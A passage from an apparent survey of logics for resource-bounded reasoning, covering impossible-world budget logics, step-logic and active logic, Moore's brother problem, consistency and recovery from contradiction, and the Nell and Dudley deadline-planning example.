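| Modus ponens | needs 2, has 0 | needs 2, has 5 | nothing more |

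Ada has the premises, both rules and plenty of memory, but she runs out of time one step before the answer. Seven units of time would have been just enough. Here, whether a child finishes in time depends on her capacity and how much of it each rule uses, whereas the textbook solution assumes that she finishes.

A limit of one step would also stop Ada after transposition. But Smets and Solaki object that counting steps does not explain what determines the limit or why reasoning stops there. Their own explanation is also incomplete, because the numbers in the example are only illustrative. They acknowledge that the evidence so far supports ranking rules by difficulty but not assigning exact values for their difficulty.

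Solaki and colleagues add the psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking takes in new information by treating the worlds where it is true as more plausible than the others, and this uses no capacity. Slow thinking applies inference rules, which does use capacity. In their example, Jill believes that the odds of surviving the first month after an operation are 90%, and she has inferred that the operation is safe. She has not inferred that 10% of patients die within the month, although she believes the conditional she needs to infer it. Doing so by modus ponens would use 3 of her 15 units of time and 2 of her 9 units of memory. But she might instead apply modus ponens to the premises for "the operation is safe", which would use the same amounts and teach her nothing new.

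Agents in both of these logics never believe both a sentence and its negation. A world can contain a hidden contradiction, but the update removes that world if a step of reasoning would make the contradiction explicit. Perlis wanted agents to notice their contradictions and work out what to give up, whereas in these logics the update rule determines what they give up.

Schwarz has a more general objection to impossible worlds. He asks what impossible situation the poor chess player had in mind when he failed to see the checkmate. It might be one in which his opponent's bishop could not move, or one in which the bishop's move was no threat, but Schwarz finds no answer plausible. The objection is weaker against Ada's model. The impossible world she starts with contains her premises but not her conclusion. We can read it as a list of what she has put together so far, much like a state of one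 of Jago's programs, without supposing that she imagines anything impossible.

Recent work uses budgets, though not always for inference. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) assign resource requirements to evidence, so that their logics can express what an agent can observe with given resources. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) also requires agents to use resources to get information, and distinguishes this from logics in which inferential actions use resources. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) describes agents by the inference rules available to them. For example, one agent may have a rule for inferring fire from smoke, while another has no rule for inferring fire.

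The closest recent work to Smets and Solaki's is Estrup's dissertation, *The problem of logical omniscience* (2025), which models the computational resources an agent's inferences use as she carries out a task with a strategy she has chosen. Jill's model lacks such a strategy, since nothing in it determines whether she uses modus ponens to learn something new or to repeat herself.

### How the steps measure up to the four demands

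As in the earlier table, "listed" means that the modeller can write the feature in.

| Logic | State | Cause | Time | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duc | not specified | partly | order only | knowing that one knows |
| Bjerring and Skipper | listed | partly | number of steps | listed |
| Jago's rule-based agents | yes | yes | number of cycles | no |
| Smets and Solaki | listed | partly | cost of each rule | listed |

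These logics handle cause and time much better than the static logics do. Jago's programs meet the demand for cause in full, because every new belief comes from a rule whose conditions the program already believes. In Smets and Solaki's logic, as in Bjerring and Skipper's, the rules apply to worlds, so Otto could again conclude that his sister is staying without believing any of the premises, though it would now take him two inferences, one about the train and one about the roads.

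Self-reference remains the weak point of these logics, because Ada runs out of time but cannot reason about having run out. Her remaining capacity is part of the model, and the modeller could add a sentence about it to her impossible worlds. But her rules apply only to sentences that mention neither knowledge nor cost, so she could not use that sentence to infer that she should guess. Smets and Solaki suggest adding introspection rules that also take effort to apply.

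The modeller also decides which steps are possible. For every inference Ada could make, the model must already contain the world that results from it. Smets and Solaki give laws for translating any statement about what she will know after a step into one about the model before the step. All her conclusions are therefore in place before she starts to think, and a critic could object to this. But any exact description of a process specifies its later stages in advance, and this does not imply that no process takes place. For example, a planet moves even though equations determine where it will be next year.

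### The reply that a specification need not reason

Defenders of these logics can answer that they are writing specifications, which nobody expects to do the reasoning they describe. Duc calls the language for speaking about agents "external". Jago likewise separates an agent's internal language, which has only simple facts and rules, from the language with B, ◇ and □ that we use to reason about the agent.

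Such a specification helps designers check a program before relying on it. Alechina, Jago and Logan use one in *Modal logics for communicating rule-based agents* to establish that a group of programs will behave correctly and within a time limit. Each transition in their models is either a rule firing or an act of communication. Alechina, Logan and colleagues automate the checking in *Verifying time and communication costs of rule-based reasoners*. They determine how many cycles and messages a group needs to solve a problem, and how it can use more of one to reduce the other. In Jago's shop, such a check would show that the owner can safely promise the iBook discount within three cycles but not within two.

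The reply is more convincing here than it was for possible-worlds models. Jago's models include every step by which the agent reaches its beliefs, which is what Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis found missing from the usual outside descriptions. A real program also takes those steps, whether or not anyone writes a logic about it. The model of Ada is a hypothesis about how a child thinks, and it would take experiments to show whether children use anything like transposition.

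But a complete description of the shop program also shows that the program cannot detect that it has run for three cycles. In Jago's models, adding the fact "it is cycle 1" and rules that lead from each cycle to the next does not fix this. Firing a clock rule takes up a cycle, so the count falls behind whenever the program does anything else. And because the program never drops a belief, after two clock rules have fired it believes that it is cycle 1, cycle 2 and cycle 3 at once.

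## How does a logic that runs inside the agent work?

The agent in step-logic, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis developed in the 1980s, can keep track of how long it has been running. At every step, it replaces its previous clock reading with a new one while applying all its other rules. Jago's shop program cannot track its running time, even if a designer gives it clock rules.

Step-logic grew out of a computer program and was an attempt to make that program's kind of reasoning exact. *Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes the program, a simulated robot with a large long-term memory and a short-term memory that holds only a few sentences. In each cycle, the sentences in short-term memory bring up associated facts from long-term memory, and the program applies modus ponens only to what is in short-term memory. In a run on the Tweety example, the conclusions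 that the bird flies and that it doesn't both end up in short-term memory, so a quick search finds the contradiction. A short-term memory of eight sentences was the smallest that worked well across several kinds of task, and larger ones did no better. The program could also search its memory to find out what it currently believed, which the paper describes as looking at "snapshots of itself as it runs".

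Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis planned eight versions, SL₀ to SL₇, one for each combination of three abilities: knowing about one's own beliefs, knowing the time, and giving up beliefs. The agent of SL₀, which proves tautologies, has none of them, and the agent of SL₇ has all three.

### Theorems that belong to a step

The agent runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An observation function, OBS, maps each step i to the finite set of sentences that the agent receives from outside at that step. These sentences may be reports from its senses or axioms that a designer supplies. A history is a possible record of the agent's run up to some point. It is a finite list of pairs, each containing a finite set of beliefs and a finite set of observations. An inference function, INF, maps each history to the finite set of sentences that the agent believes next.

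With these definitions, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis can say what the agent believes at every step. Write Thmᵢ for its beliefs at step i. Then:

> Thm₀ = ∅
>
> Thmᵢ = INF(⟨Thm₀, OBS(1)⟩, ⟨Thm₁, OBS(2)⟩, …, ⟨Thmᵢ₋₁, OBS(i)⟩)

The agent starts with no beliefs, and its beliefs at each later step depend on what it has believed and observed so far. A sentence in Thmᵢ is called an i-theorem. Unlike in ordinary logic, a sentence can be a theorem at step 5 but not at step 4 or 6.

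Suppose Otto receives his three sentences about the train, his sister and the spare bed (p, p → q and q → r) as observations at step 1, and his INF keeps his existing beliefs and adds whatever a single use of modus ponens yields. He then believes three sentences at step 1, adds q at step 2 and r at step 3. Brody and Perlis use the same three formulas in *Diasynchronic Logic* to introduce a later version of the logic, and comment that logical consequence is here "not an instantaneous relation but a process that unfolds over time".

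The definitions leave much about INF open. INF must return a finite set, so Otto can never believe all the consequences of his beliefs at one step. But a modeller can choose an INF that adds r at step 2, or one that adds a sentence unrelated to the others. Timing also varies from one INF to another. In Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's illustration of the definitions, an agent that believes birds fly learns at step 3 that Tweety is a bird and believes at the same step that Tweety flies. Under the rules of SL₇, it would not believe that Tweety flies until step 4. Whether the steps amount to reasoning therefore depends on the rules behind INF.

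### The seven rules

SL₇ is a family of logics, and the one Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis work out has seven rules. Its language includes three special predicates. Now(i) means that the time is i, K(i, α) means that the agent believed α at step i, and Contra({α, ¬α}, i) means that the agent believed both α and its negation at step i. K here is a predicate in the agent's own language that applies to a name for the sentence α.

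| Rule | At step i | At step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | – | Now(i+1) |
| Observation | – | α, if α is in OBS(i+1) |
| Modus ponens | α and α → β | β |
| Quantified modus ponens | P₁a, …, Pₙa and ∀x[(P₁x ∧ … ∧ Pₙx) → Qx] | Qa |
| Negative introspection | α is part of a belief but not itself a belief | ¬K(i, α) |
| Contradiction | α and ¬α | Contra({α, ¬α}, i) |
| Inheritance | α | α, with two exceptions |

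At each step the agent applies every rule in every way it can, so its observations completely determine its beliefs. If it never observes anything, its only belief at step i is Now(i), which gives the current time.

Quantified modus ponens lets the agent infer "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird" and "all birds fly". The version in the table allows several conditions, which the brother problem requires.

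Negative introspection applies only to sentences that occur inside something the agent believes. Suppose that at step i the agent believes p and p → q but does not yet believe q. Since q occurs inside p → q, at step i+1 the agent has both q, by modus ponens, and ¬K(i, q), the belief that it did not have q at step i. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis explain the restriction with a remark that could come from an awareness logic: "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it." But here what Otto is aware of depends on his beliefs, not on the modeller's choice, and changes as they do.

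The contradiction rule detects a contradiction only when the agent believes both a sentence and its negation. An agent may believe that the keys are in the coat or in the car, that they are not in the coat, and that they are not in the car. These beliefs cannot all be true, but none is the negation of another, so the agent may hold them indefinitely. It will notice the problem only if it can infer, for instance, that the keys are in the car.

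Without inheritance, the agent would forget almost everything from one step to the next. Otto would have q at step 2 but no longer have q → r, so he could never reach r. *On the reasoning of real word agents* calls inheritance a reasonable default and adds that what is justified now may not be justified later. SL₇ makes two exceptions. The agent never inherits a sentence of the form Now(i), since it is false by the next step. It also does not inherit α from step i to step i+1 if at step i it has a note that α was part of a contradiction at step i−1. So the agent needs one step to note a contradiction and another to drop the two sentences involved. It keeps the note, because it will always be true that there was a contradiction at that step. One of the dropped sentences may still appear at the next step if another rule produces it again.

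The agent attaches a step number to its clock readings and to its records of contradictions and of what it did not know, but not to its other beliefs. If it did not know B at step 5, that remains true after it learns B at step 8, so it can believe both ¬K(5, B) and B without contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered attaching a step number to every belief, but an agent that believed only "B at step 8" would need further rules to infer that B was still true at step 9.

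### Why self-knowledge comes a step late

In Moore's example, a man reasons that he has no brother, since he would know if he had one. Let B be "I have a brother". The obvious way to write his principle is:

> ∀x[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x, B)) → ¬B]

The man's rule is that if it is now x and I do not know at x that I have a brother, then I have none. To apply it at step 5, he needs ¬K(5, B) among his beliefs at step 5, but adding it would change the set he has just scanned. A complete list of what he did not believe during the scan would include ¬K(5, B) itself, and adding that belief would make the list wrong. "What he believed at step 5" would then refer to different sets before and after he looked.

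Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis add that even an oracle that put all the right statements of ignorance into the set at once would not help, because the set would then be infinite. So the man can know only that he did not know something a moment ago, and his principle has to become:

> ∀x[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x − 1, B)) → ¬B]

This is the brother axiom. It contains no real arithmetic, because a predicate meaning "known just a moment ago" could replace K(x − 1, B).

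Only the argument about the scanned set requires the delay. Restricting negative introspection to parts of the man's current beliefs keeps the set finite, and would do so without a delay. The delay alone would not, since at step 6 there are still infinitely many things that he did not believe at step 5. An algorithm that queries itself does not need the delay either, because it does not have to store its answers, whereas the man in step-logic has to store his to use them as premises.

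### The brother problem

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wrote a PROLOG program that applies the seven rules, and ran it on three versions of Moore's example. In each version, the man receives the brother axiom and the sentence P → B at step i, where P is some fact that would imply he has a brother, such as "my parents have two sons". The versions differ in what else he receives.

If he receives nothing else, he acquires these beliefs:

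| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| i | Now(i), P → B, the brother axiom |
| i+1 | Now(i+1), ¬K(i, B), ¬K(i, ¬B), ¬K(i, P) |
| i+2 | Now(i+2), **¬B**, ¬K(i+1, B), ¬K(i+1, ¬B), ¬K(i+1, P) |

B, ¬B and P all appear within formulas he believes at step i, but he does not believe any of the three, so at step i+1 he notes that he did not know them. He also has Now(i+1) at that step. These are the two conditions of the brother axiom with x = i+1, so at step i+2 he concludes by quantified modus ponens that he has no brother, based on what he did not know at step i.

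In the second version he also receives B at step i, perhaps because someone mentions his brother. At step i+1 he notes that he knew neither P nor ¬B, but he makes no such note about B, because he knew it. The brother axiom therefore does not apply, so he correctly avoids concluding that he has no brother, and he inherits B from one step to the next.

In the third version he receives P instead. He has the evidence that he has a brother, but has not yet drawn the conclusion. Leaving out the clock readings, his beliefs develop as follows:

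| Step | New or newly derived beliefs | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| i | P → B, the brother axiom, P | He receives all three |
| i+1 | B, ¬K(i, B), ¬K(i, ¬B) | He infers B and notes that he did not have it before |
| i+2 | ¬B, ¬K(i+1, ¬B) | He applies the brother axiom to his earlier ignorance |
| i+3 | Contra({B, ¬B}, i+2) | He notes the contradiction |
| i+4 | B, Contra({B, ¬B}, i+3) | He inherits neither B nor ¬B, but derives B again |

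At step i+1 he correctly believes that he has a brother and that he did not know it at step i. The brother axiom treats that earlier ignorance as evidence that he has no brother, so at step i+2 he has both B and ¬B. At step i+3 he still has both and notes the contradiction. He inherits neither at step i+4, but he derives B again from P and P → B, which he still has at step i+3 because they were not part of the contradiction. He cannot derive ¬B again at step i+4, because he would need to believe at step i+3 that he had not known B at step i+2, and he had known it. He still has his note that he did not know B at step i, but it is now too old for the brother axiom to use.

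Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis argue that a logic judged by its final set of theorems cannot handle this version, though it could imitate the other two if it had some device for introspection. If every sentence the man ever derives is collected in one set, that set will contain both B and ¬B. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the set will also contain every other sentence in the language and give no reason to prefer B. The man recovers because he has only finitely many beliefs at step i+2 and draws only finitely many conclusions before he deals with the contradiction. He also relies on the order of events. He rejects ¬B because it rests on out-of-date ignorance, but the set does not record when he derived each sentence.

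This is a problem for a logic that collects conclusions as a reasoner draws them, but not for every static logic. In Moore's own logic for such cases, "I do not know B" is true only if B is missing from the man's finished set of beliefs. B follows from P and P → B, so it is in that set. The man therefore never concludes ¬B, and no contradiction arises. But to apply this definition himself, he would first have to settle whether B follows from everything he believes, and no procedure can always settle that kind of question in first-order logic. The man in step-logic makes a mistake that Moore's idealised reasoner avoids, but he corrects it two steps later.

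His recovery also depends on some luck. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that the case "works out somewhat fortuitously". Suppose instead that the man has already concluded, as in the first version, that he has no brother, and that at a later step t his mother tells him that he has one. He now has B and ¬B. He notes the contradiction at t+1 and has neither sentence at t+2. He cannot derive B again, because only his mother's report gave it to him. At t+3 he notes that he did not know B at t+2, and at t+4 he again concludes that he has no brother. The rules have made him discard a true report in favour of an assumption, the opposite of what the brother axiom was for.

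Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues describe two further failures of the early rules. If an agent believes Q, Q → R and Q → ¬R, it will derive R and ¬R again at every step, because dropping them leaves the three original beliefs in place. And if an agent infers Q from P and later gives up P, it keeps Q. For example, an agent that believes the bank is shut because it is Sunday may still believe the bank is shut after learning that it is Monday. A fuller treatment has to record which beliefs each conclusion came from.

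### When a premise outlives its moment

The brother axiom depends on its exact form. In ordinary logic, "if A and B, then C" is equivalent to "if A, then if B, then C". Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tried the second form:

> ∀x[Now(x) → (¬K(x − 1, B) → ¬B)]

At step i+1 the man has Now(i+1), so at step i+2 he can derive:

> ¬K(i, B) → ¬B

This conditional was reasonable at step i+1, when step i had just passed. But he inherits it like any ordinary belief because it does not contain Now. He also inherits ¬K(i, B), which will always be true. From step i+3 on, he can combine the two at every step to conclude that he has no brother, whatever he has learned since. In the third version of the problem, he also derives B from P at every step, so the contradiction never goes away.

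Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this a dangling time parameter. The number i stood for the moment just before the present, and it stayed in the conditional after that was no longer true. The original form of the axiom prevents this because the man must satisfy both conditions at once to draw a conclusion from it, and he has Now(i+1) only at step i+1. Another remedy is a special inference rule that leads straight from Now(i) and ¬K(i−1, B) to ¬B. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis think this would be even safer, but they prefer an axiom because the agent itself believes it and can reason about it. They are not satisfied with either remedy, since an agent's safety should not depend on which of two equivalent sentences its designer writes.

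A similar difficulty arises for agents that act. Ismail and Shapiro (2000), in *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, work with an agent called Cassie, which has run on a mobile robot and in simulations. Suppose Cassie should leave the building when the fire alarm sounds, and a designer writes the rule "for every time t, when the alarm sounds at t, leave the building". If somebody then tells Cassie that the alarm sounded in the past, the report fits the rule and Cassie leaves, although there is no danger.

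The designer could add the condition "t is now", as the brother axiom does, so that the rule becomes "when the alarm sounds at t and t is now, leave the building". Ismail and Shapiro reject this because, in their logic, any statement that is true only for a while must include the time at which it holds. "t is now" would have to become "t is now at t", which is also true of every past time, so Cassie would again respond to an old alarm. Step-logic avoids this problem because Now(i) has no date attached and the agent drops it after one step.

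Their other objection does apply to step-logic. Suppose an agent learns that John believes it is now 2 o'clock. An hour later, the same sentence in its memory means that John has a belief nobody reported. The agent of SL₇ drops only sentences of the form Now(i), so it would inherit a sentence about John's beliefs that contains Now. Ismail and Shapiro instead keep "now" out of Cassie's language. They use a pointer outside the language that refers to Cassie's term for the current time and advances when Cassie acts.

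They also point out that reasoning about the present can change what time it is. The man's clock reading is a small example, since anything he infers from Now(i+1) arrives at step i+2. Ismail and Shapiro propose giving an agent several nows at once, with shorter ones inside longer ones, whereas SL₇ has only one size of now. Under their proposal, working out whether it is raining might outlast the present moment but not the present hour.

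### From step-logic to active logic

As the systems grew, their designers began to call them active logics. *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* presents active logic as a revision of step-logic for planning under deadlines. The basic design stayed the same. An agent believes each sentence when it first proves it but may reject it later, so its current beliefs are usually only some of the sentences it has proved so far. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues also treat an inference as a kind of observation, so new information may come from the agent's own reasoning as well as from its senses. The clock is the simplest source of such information. If a robot that takes one reasoning step a second wakes at 8 am and believes "if it is noon, eat lunch", then after 14,400 steps it will conclude that it should eat, without being told anything new.

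Active logic added a history that the agent can consult. The inference function of step-logic already receives the agent's whole history, but the seven rules of SL₇ use only its last entry. The agent has a record of what it did not know and of its contradictions, but no rule gives it a record of what it believed. In active logic, an agent that believes α at step t can later believe Know(t, "α"), meaning that it believed α at t. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* describes this as a working memory whose contents pass into the history at the next step. With such a record, the man whose mother has corrected him could drop the belief that he has a brother and still find that he once held it. An agent could also compare the current time with the step at which it began a task and conclude that it has spent too long on it.

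Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues make these records optional because there are so many of them. Even the man in the first version of the brother problem accumulates useless beliefs. After he concludes that he has no brother, he adds two sentences at every step, one to note that he did not know B a step ago and one to note the same about P. In the published trace, he has 2k + 6 beliefs k steps after he starts. The Maryland group suggests treating a step as about a tenth of a second, which would give him more than 72,000 beliefs after an hour. He would have even more under a strict reading of the rule, because K(i, B) is part of ¬K(i, B) and he does not believe it, so he should also note that he did not believe that he had known B. The trace leaves such sentences out.

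Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues call this "litter-bugging" and consider it the biggest shortcoming of the active logics studied up to then. It also makes the idea of a step less clear, because an agent that draws thousands of conclusions in parallel does far more in one step than an agent that draws three. They describe two ways to limit the work. The agent can apply its rules only to a few beliefs in short-term memory, selected for their relevance to what it is currently thinking about. Each rule can also use up part of a fixed capacity, so that refining a complicated plan uses more of it than a single application of modus ponens.

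Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues state a theorem that an agent with room for only two beliefs in short-term memory can eventually reach every conclusion of an agent with unlimited memory, given a suitable method for fetching beliefs. But the theorem applies only if the agent's rules never make it give up a belief. The clock violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover the time-bound reasoning that the logic was designed for.

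Active logic also lets the agent reason about its own reasoning without a second logic. The agent puts a belief in quotation marks and can then mention the quoted sentence in further beliefs, as it would any other object. The same rules apply to beliefs about trains and to beliefs about beliefs. This avoids a problem with having a separate supervisor decide how long the agent should think. The supervisor's own decisions take time, so it would seem to need a supervisor as well. *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* describes a reasoner who pauses partway through a problem to assess her progress. The assessment may take several seconds or minutes, and she has to allow for that too, perhaps by deciding to stop assessing and push on. In active logic she can do so because the clock keeps running during the assessment, and each reading is added to the beliefs she is reasoning with.

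Brody and Perlis take this further by letting an agent monitor a single thought while it is forming. Their agent completes one thought at a time, and each thought takes several steps. An agent counting the people in a room might begin with "there are 8 people", change the number to 9 and then 10 as more come in, notice that the thought is taking too long, and settle for "at least 10". That may be enough to conclude that the room is over capacity. Thinking one thought at a time also reduces the number of useless conclusions, because the agent draws an inference only after choosing it. But the agent now needs a method for choosing, and Brody and Perlis warn that a badly designed method could keep it from reaching conclusions that an ordinary active logic would eventually draw.

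## Can such an agent be correct, keep deadlines and reason about others?

Under the standard definition of knowledge, an agent's knowledge is guaranteed to be free of contradictions and to include everything that follows from it. An agent that runs on step-logic has neither guarantee. It may start from false premises, believe a sentence and its negation at once, and have to act halfway through a proof. The designers of step-logic have tried to recover some of what the logic gives up, partly by proving theorems about it and by solving test problems with it.

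### Consistency at each step

In ordinary logic, an interpretation settles which sentences of a language are true. A reasoner whose beliefs change needs more than one, so Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues use an endless sequence of interpretations, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, one for each step. The sequence is a step-model of the agent's theory if it meets three conditions:

- Now(i) is true in Mᵢ.
- K(j, α) is true in Mᵢ exactly when the agent believed α at step j.
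- Every sentence the agent believes at step i is true in Mᵢ.

A step-model represents the world as the agent takes it to be, so a sentence can be true in M₅ and false in M₆ only because the agent has changed its mind. The soundness theorem for step-logic states that whatever the agent believes at step i is true in the Mᵢ of every step-model. This follows directly from the last condition and doesn't show that the beliefs are true of the real world.

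Step-models are more useful for proving consistency. If a theory has one, the agent's beliefs at each step are consistent, since a single interpretation makes them all true. But in the third version of the brother problem, the man at one point believes both that he has a brother and that he has none. No interpretation makes both true, so his theory has no step-model and the soundness theorem does not apply to it. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues acknowledge that many interesting active logics also lack step-models.

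By their consistency theorem, an agent with the seven rules of SL₇ has consistent beliefs at every step if each sentence it observes is logically valid and does not contain the predicate Now. The second condition excludes even logical truths such as "if Now(5), then not not Now(5)". An agent that believed this sentence at step 5 would infer "not not Now(5)" at step 6, when it was already false. The agent would then keep the false belief indefinitely, because the inheritance rule filters out only sentences of the form Now(i).

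The theorem covers few useful agents. An agent that receives only logical truths learns nothing about trains or brothers, and the brother axiom violates both conditions. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis proved consistency separately for each version of the brother problem. The man's beliefs are consistent at every step in the first two versions, and from some step onwards in the third.

### Recovering from contradictions

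A fallible agent may be able to regain consistency after losing it. A set of rules is self-stabilising if, after any finite set of observations, however contradictory, an agent that uses the rules eventually reaches consistent beliefs and keeps them consistent. Rules that made the agent forget everything at each step would qualify trivially, so the difficulty is recovering consistency without forgetting too much.

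Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis discussed this property in 1990. Elgot-Drapkin's 1988 thesis had already conjectured that active logics can regain consistency under suitable circumstances, but did not specify them. The seven rules of SL₇ lack the property because they can make an agent rederive the same contradiction at every step.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues later proved part of the conjecture for a logic that stores each belief with its derivations. A derivation is the set of earlier beliefs that the agent used to reach the belief, so a belief reached in two ways has two derivations. When a contradiction appears, the agent marks as distrusted the contradictory pair, the beliefs that led to either of that pair, and any belief whose every derivation contains something distrusted. It does not inherit distrusted sentences or reason from them.

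Suppose an agent starts with four beliefs: today is Sunday, the bank is shut if today is Sunday, the bank staff are on strike, and the bank is shut if the staff are on strike. At step 2 it has inferred that the bank is shut, both from Sunday and from the strike, and someone tells it that today is not Sunday. At step 3 it marks "today is Sunday" and "today is not Sunday" as distrusted and inherits neither. By step 4 it has also dropped the derivation that relied on Sunday, but it still believes that the bank is shut because of the strike. Without the strike, it would have dropped that conclusion, whereas an agent using the earlier rules would have kept it.

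By the theorem, if the observations eventually stop and none of them mentions distrust, there is a step after which the agent has no distrusted beliefs. From then on, its beliefs contain no direct contradiction, meaning no sentence together with its negation.

This is weaker than self-stabilisation. An agent might believe "if it rains, the match is off", "if it does not rain, the match is off" and "the match is not off". These beliefs cannot all be true. But if the agent can infer anything about the match only by modus ponens, and believes neither that it will rain nor that it won't, it never derives a direct contradiction and keeps all three beliefs permanently. The logic also has no clock rule, so the theorem does not cover an agent that keeps track of the time.

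Recovering from a contradiction can also make an agent give up more beliefs than it needs to. An agent that starts with Q, Q → R and Q → ¬R comes to distrust all three, although any two of them are consistent. The bank's customer no longer has any view about whether it is Sunday. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues had not yet worked out in general which beliefs survive.

They also had to justify the resources needed to store derivations. They suggest that everyday chains of reasoning are short, because people keep checking their conclusions against the world, and that people rarely look for a second proof of what they already believe. For example, someone who sees what looks like his truck in the car park doesn't go out and try the key in the door. Storage would take much more resources in mathematics, where derivations are long.

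An agent can also weaken a faulty rule instead of discarding it. Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, do this in ALMA 2.0, a version of the Active Logic Machine, the group's general program for running active logic. Their agent believes that all molluscs have shells, that cephalopods are molluscs and that cephalopods have no shells. It then learns that Steve is a cephalopod, and concludes both that Steve has a shell and that he does not. A further axiom makes it change the rule about molluscs to "molluscs typically have shells". Another principle makes it restore the conclusion from the narrower category, so it again believes that Steve has no shell.

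Goldberg and Perlis had the agent ask itself at each step whether it believed that Steve had a shell. For step 3 it answered "no", because it had just noticed the contradiction. For step 5, when it had derived both conclusions again, it answered "yes" and "no". For step 8 it answered "no", this time because it had restored the belief that he had none. The agent reached the right answer, but it relied on its designers for the principle that narrower categories take precedence.

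### Soundness for an agent that contradicts itself

A rule is sound in the ordinary sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Contradictory premises are never all true, so by this standard an agent that holds them may infer anything. In *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008) looked for a standard that would separate good inferences from bad ones even when the premises contradict each other.

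They start from the idea that beliefs seem consistent to an agent until it notices that they are not. Their example is Fred, who believes that John is from the Midwest, that John is unhappy if he is from the Midwest, and that John is happy. Fred has never put these beliefs together, as if he did not realise that "happy" in one belief and "unhappy" in another are about the same thing.

Anderson and colleagues represent this with an "apperception function", which attaches a number to each occurrence of a simple sentence in the agent's beliefs. Occurrences with different numbers count as different sentences, so "John is happy₁" and "John is not happy₂" can both be true. A numbering that makes the beliefs consistent always exists, since one can give every occurrence its own number.

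A sentence about the world is a one-step active consequence of the agent's beliefs if some numbering makes the beliefs consistent and the sentence follows from the numbered beliefs in ordinary logic, after any belief that directly contradicts another is removed. Separate clauses cover sentences about the agent itself. For example, Now(6) is a consequence of Now(5), and so is "at step 5 I believed that it was step 5". A rule is active-sound if its conclusion is always a one-step active consequence of its premises.

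| Inference | Sound in ordinary logic? | Active-sound? |
|---|---|---|
| From p and p → q to q, when the beliefs are consistent | yes | yes |
| The same, when the agent also believes ¬p | yes | no |
| From p and ¬p to any sentence whatever | yes | no |
| From Now(5) to Now(5) | yes | no |
| From Now(5) to ¬Now(5) | no | yes |

A contradiction no longer implies every sentence, because it does not imply self-contradictory ones such as ¬(p → p). The definition allows only numberings that make the beliefs consistent, and no consistent set of sentences implies ¬(p → p). When the agent's beliefs about the world are consistent to begin with, every rule that is sound in ordinary logic remains sound.

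When an agent's beliefs are inconsistent, two inferences that are each sound may not be sound together. Suppose an agent believes p, p → q and ¬q. It may infer q by treating the q in ¬q as a different sentence. It may instead infer q → r from ¬q, since a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true. But no single numbering allows both conclusions.

In an earlier version of Anderson and colleagues' semantics, the agent erased all the numbers after every step. Johan Hovold showed that this brought back the problem the semantics was meant to solve. At the first step, the agent could infer q → r from ¬q. At the second step, with the numbers gone, it could use p, p → q and q → r to infer r, where r can be any sentence.

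The corrected version keeps the numbers, but an agent can infer less as it treats more occurrences as different sentences. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that many agents would soon run out of interesting conclusions. For practical use, they therefore erase the numbers again and leave out the rule for inferring q → r from ¬q. They leave open which combinations of rules would let an agent infer the most without letting it infer everything.

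This semantics limits what an agent may conclude, but not how soon. If Otto's beliefs are p, p → q and q → r, then r is already a one-step active consequence, although he needs two steps to reach it by modus ponens. Anderson and colleagues intend this, because their definition has to cover every active logic, including one with a rule that makes both inferences at once. They also describe an "ideal" agent that draws all its one-step consequences at every step. If its beliefs about the world are consistent, this agent is logically omniscient. Omniscience is therefore the upper limit of what the theory permits, and how close a real agent comes to it depends on its rules.

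An agent that is correct in this sense can also still have false beliefs. For example, an agent that believes p, p → q and ¬q may soundly infer q, which contradicts its belief in ¬q. The definition assumes an unchanging world, a single agent and a language without quantifiers.

### Saving Nell before the train arrives

Step-logic's designers had the Nell and Dudley problem in mind from the start, but Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis did not solve it in 1990. Madhura Nirkhe, Sarit Kraus, Michael Miller and Perlis later solved it in active logic. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues present a simple version in which Nell is tied to the railway track 30 paces from Dudley, and the train will reach her in 50 units of time. Dudley has never rescued anyone, so he cannot usefully estimate in advance how long planning will take.

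He plans backwards from the goal. To get Nell out of danger, he must pull her off the track, which requires her to be untied. To untie her, he must be at the track, which requires him to run there. At each step he refines the plan and estimates how long the rest will take, including the time for both thinking and acting.

| Step | Plan so far | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull Nell clear | not yet computed (0) |
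| 2 | Release her, pull her clear | 2 |
| 3 | Run to the track, release her in three stages, pull her clear | 7 |
| 4 | The same, with home as the starting point of the run | 9 |

Each estimate is for the plan as it stood one step earlier. The 2 at step 2 consists of one unit to set the time of the pull and one to carry it out. At step 3 Dudley adds 5 for the release, 2 to plan it and 3 to do it. He calls the plan feasible as long as the estimate plus the current time does not exceed 50. If the total exceeds 50, he freezes the plan and works on another, though he may return to it later.

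The estimate of 9 at step 4 still leaves out the time for the run, because Dudley has only just determined his starting point. If each pace takes one unit, the run takes 30, the release 3 and the pull 1. These actions total 34 units, which leaves 16 for thought, and he has already used 4 of those.

His estimates therefore cover only the parts of the plan he has already worked out. If Nell were 60 paces away, his first four steps would look the same, and he would call a hopeless plan feasible until he took the length of the run into account. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues say that only the advancing clock accounts for planning still to be done. The clock does at least count all of his thinking, whereas they found that other planners left out the time spent reflecting on a plan.

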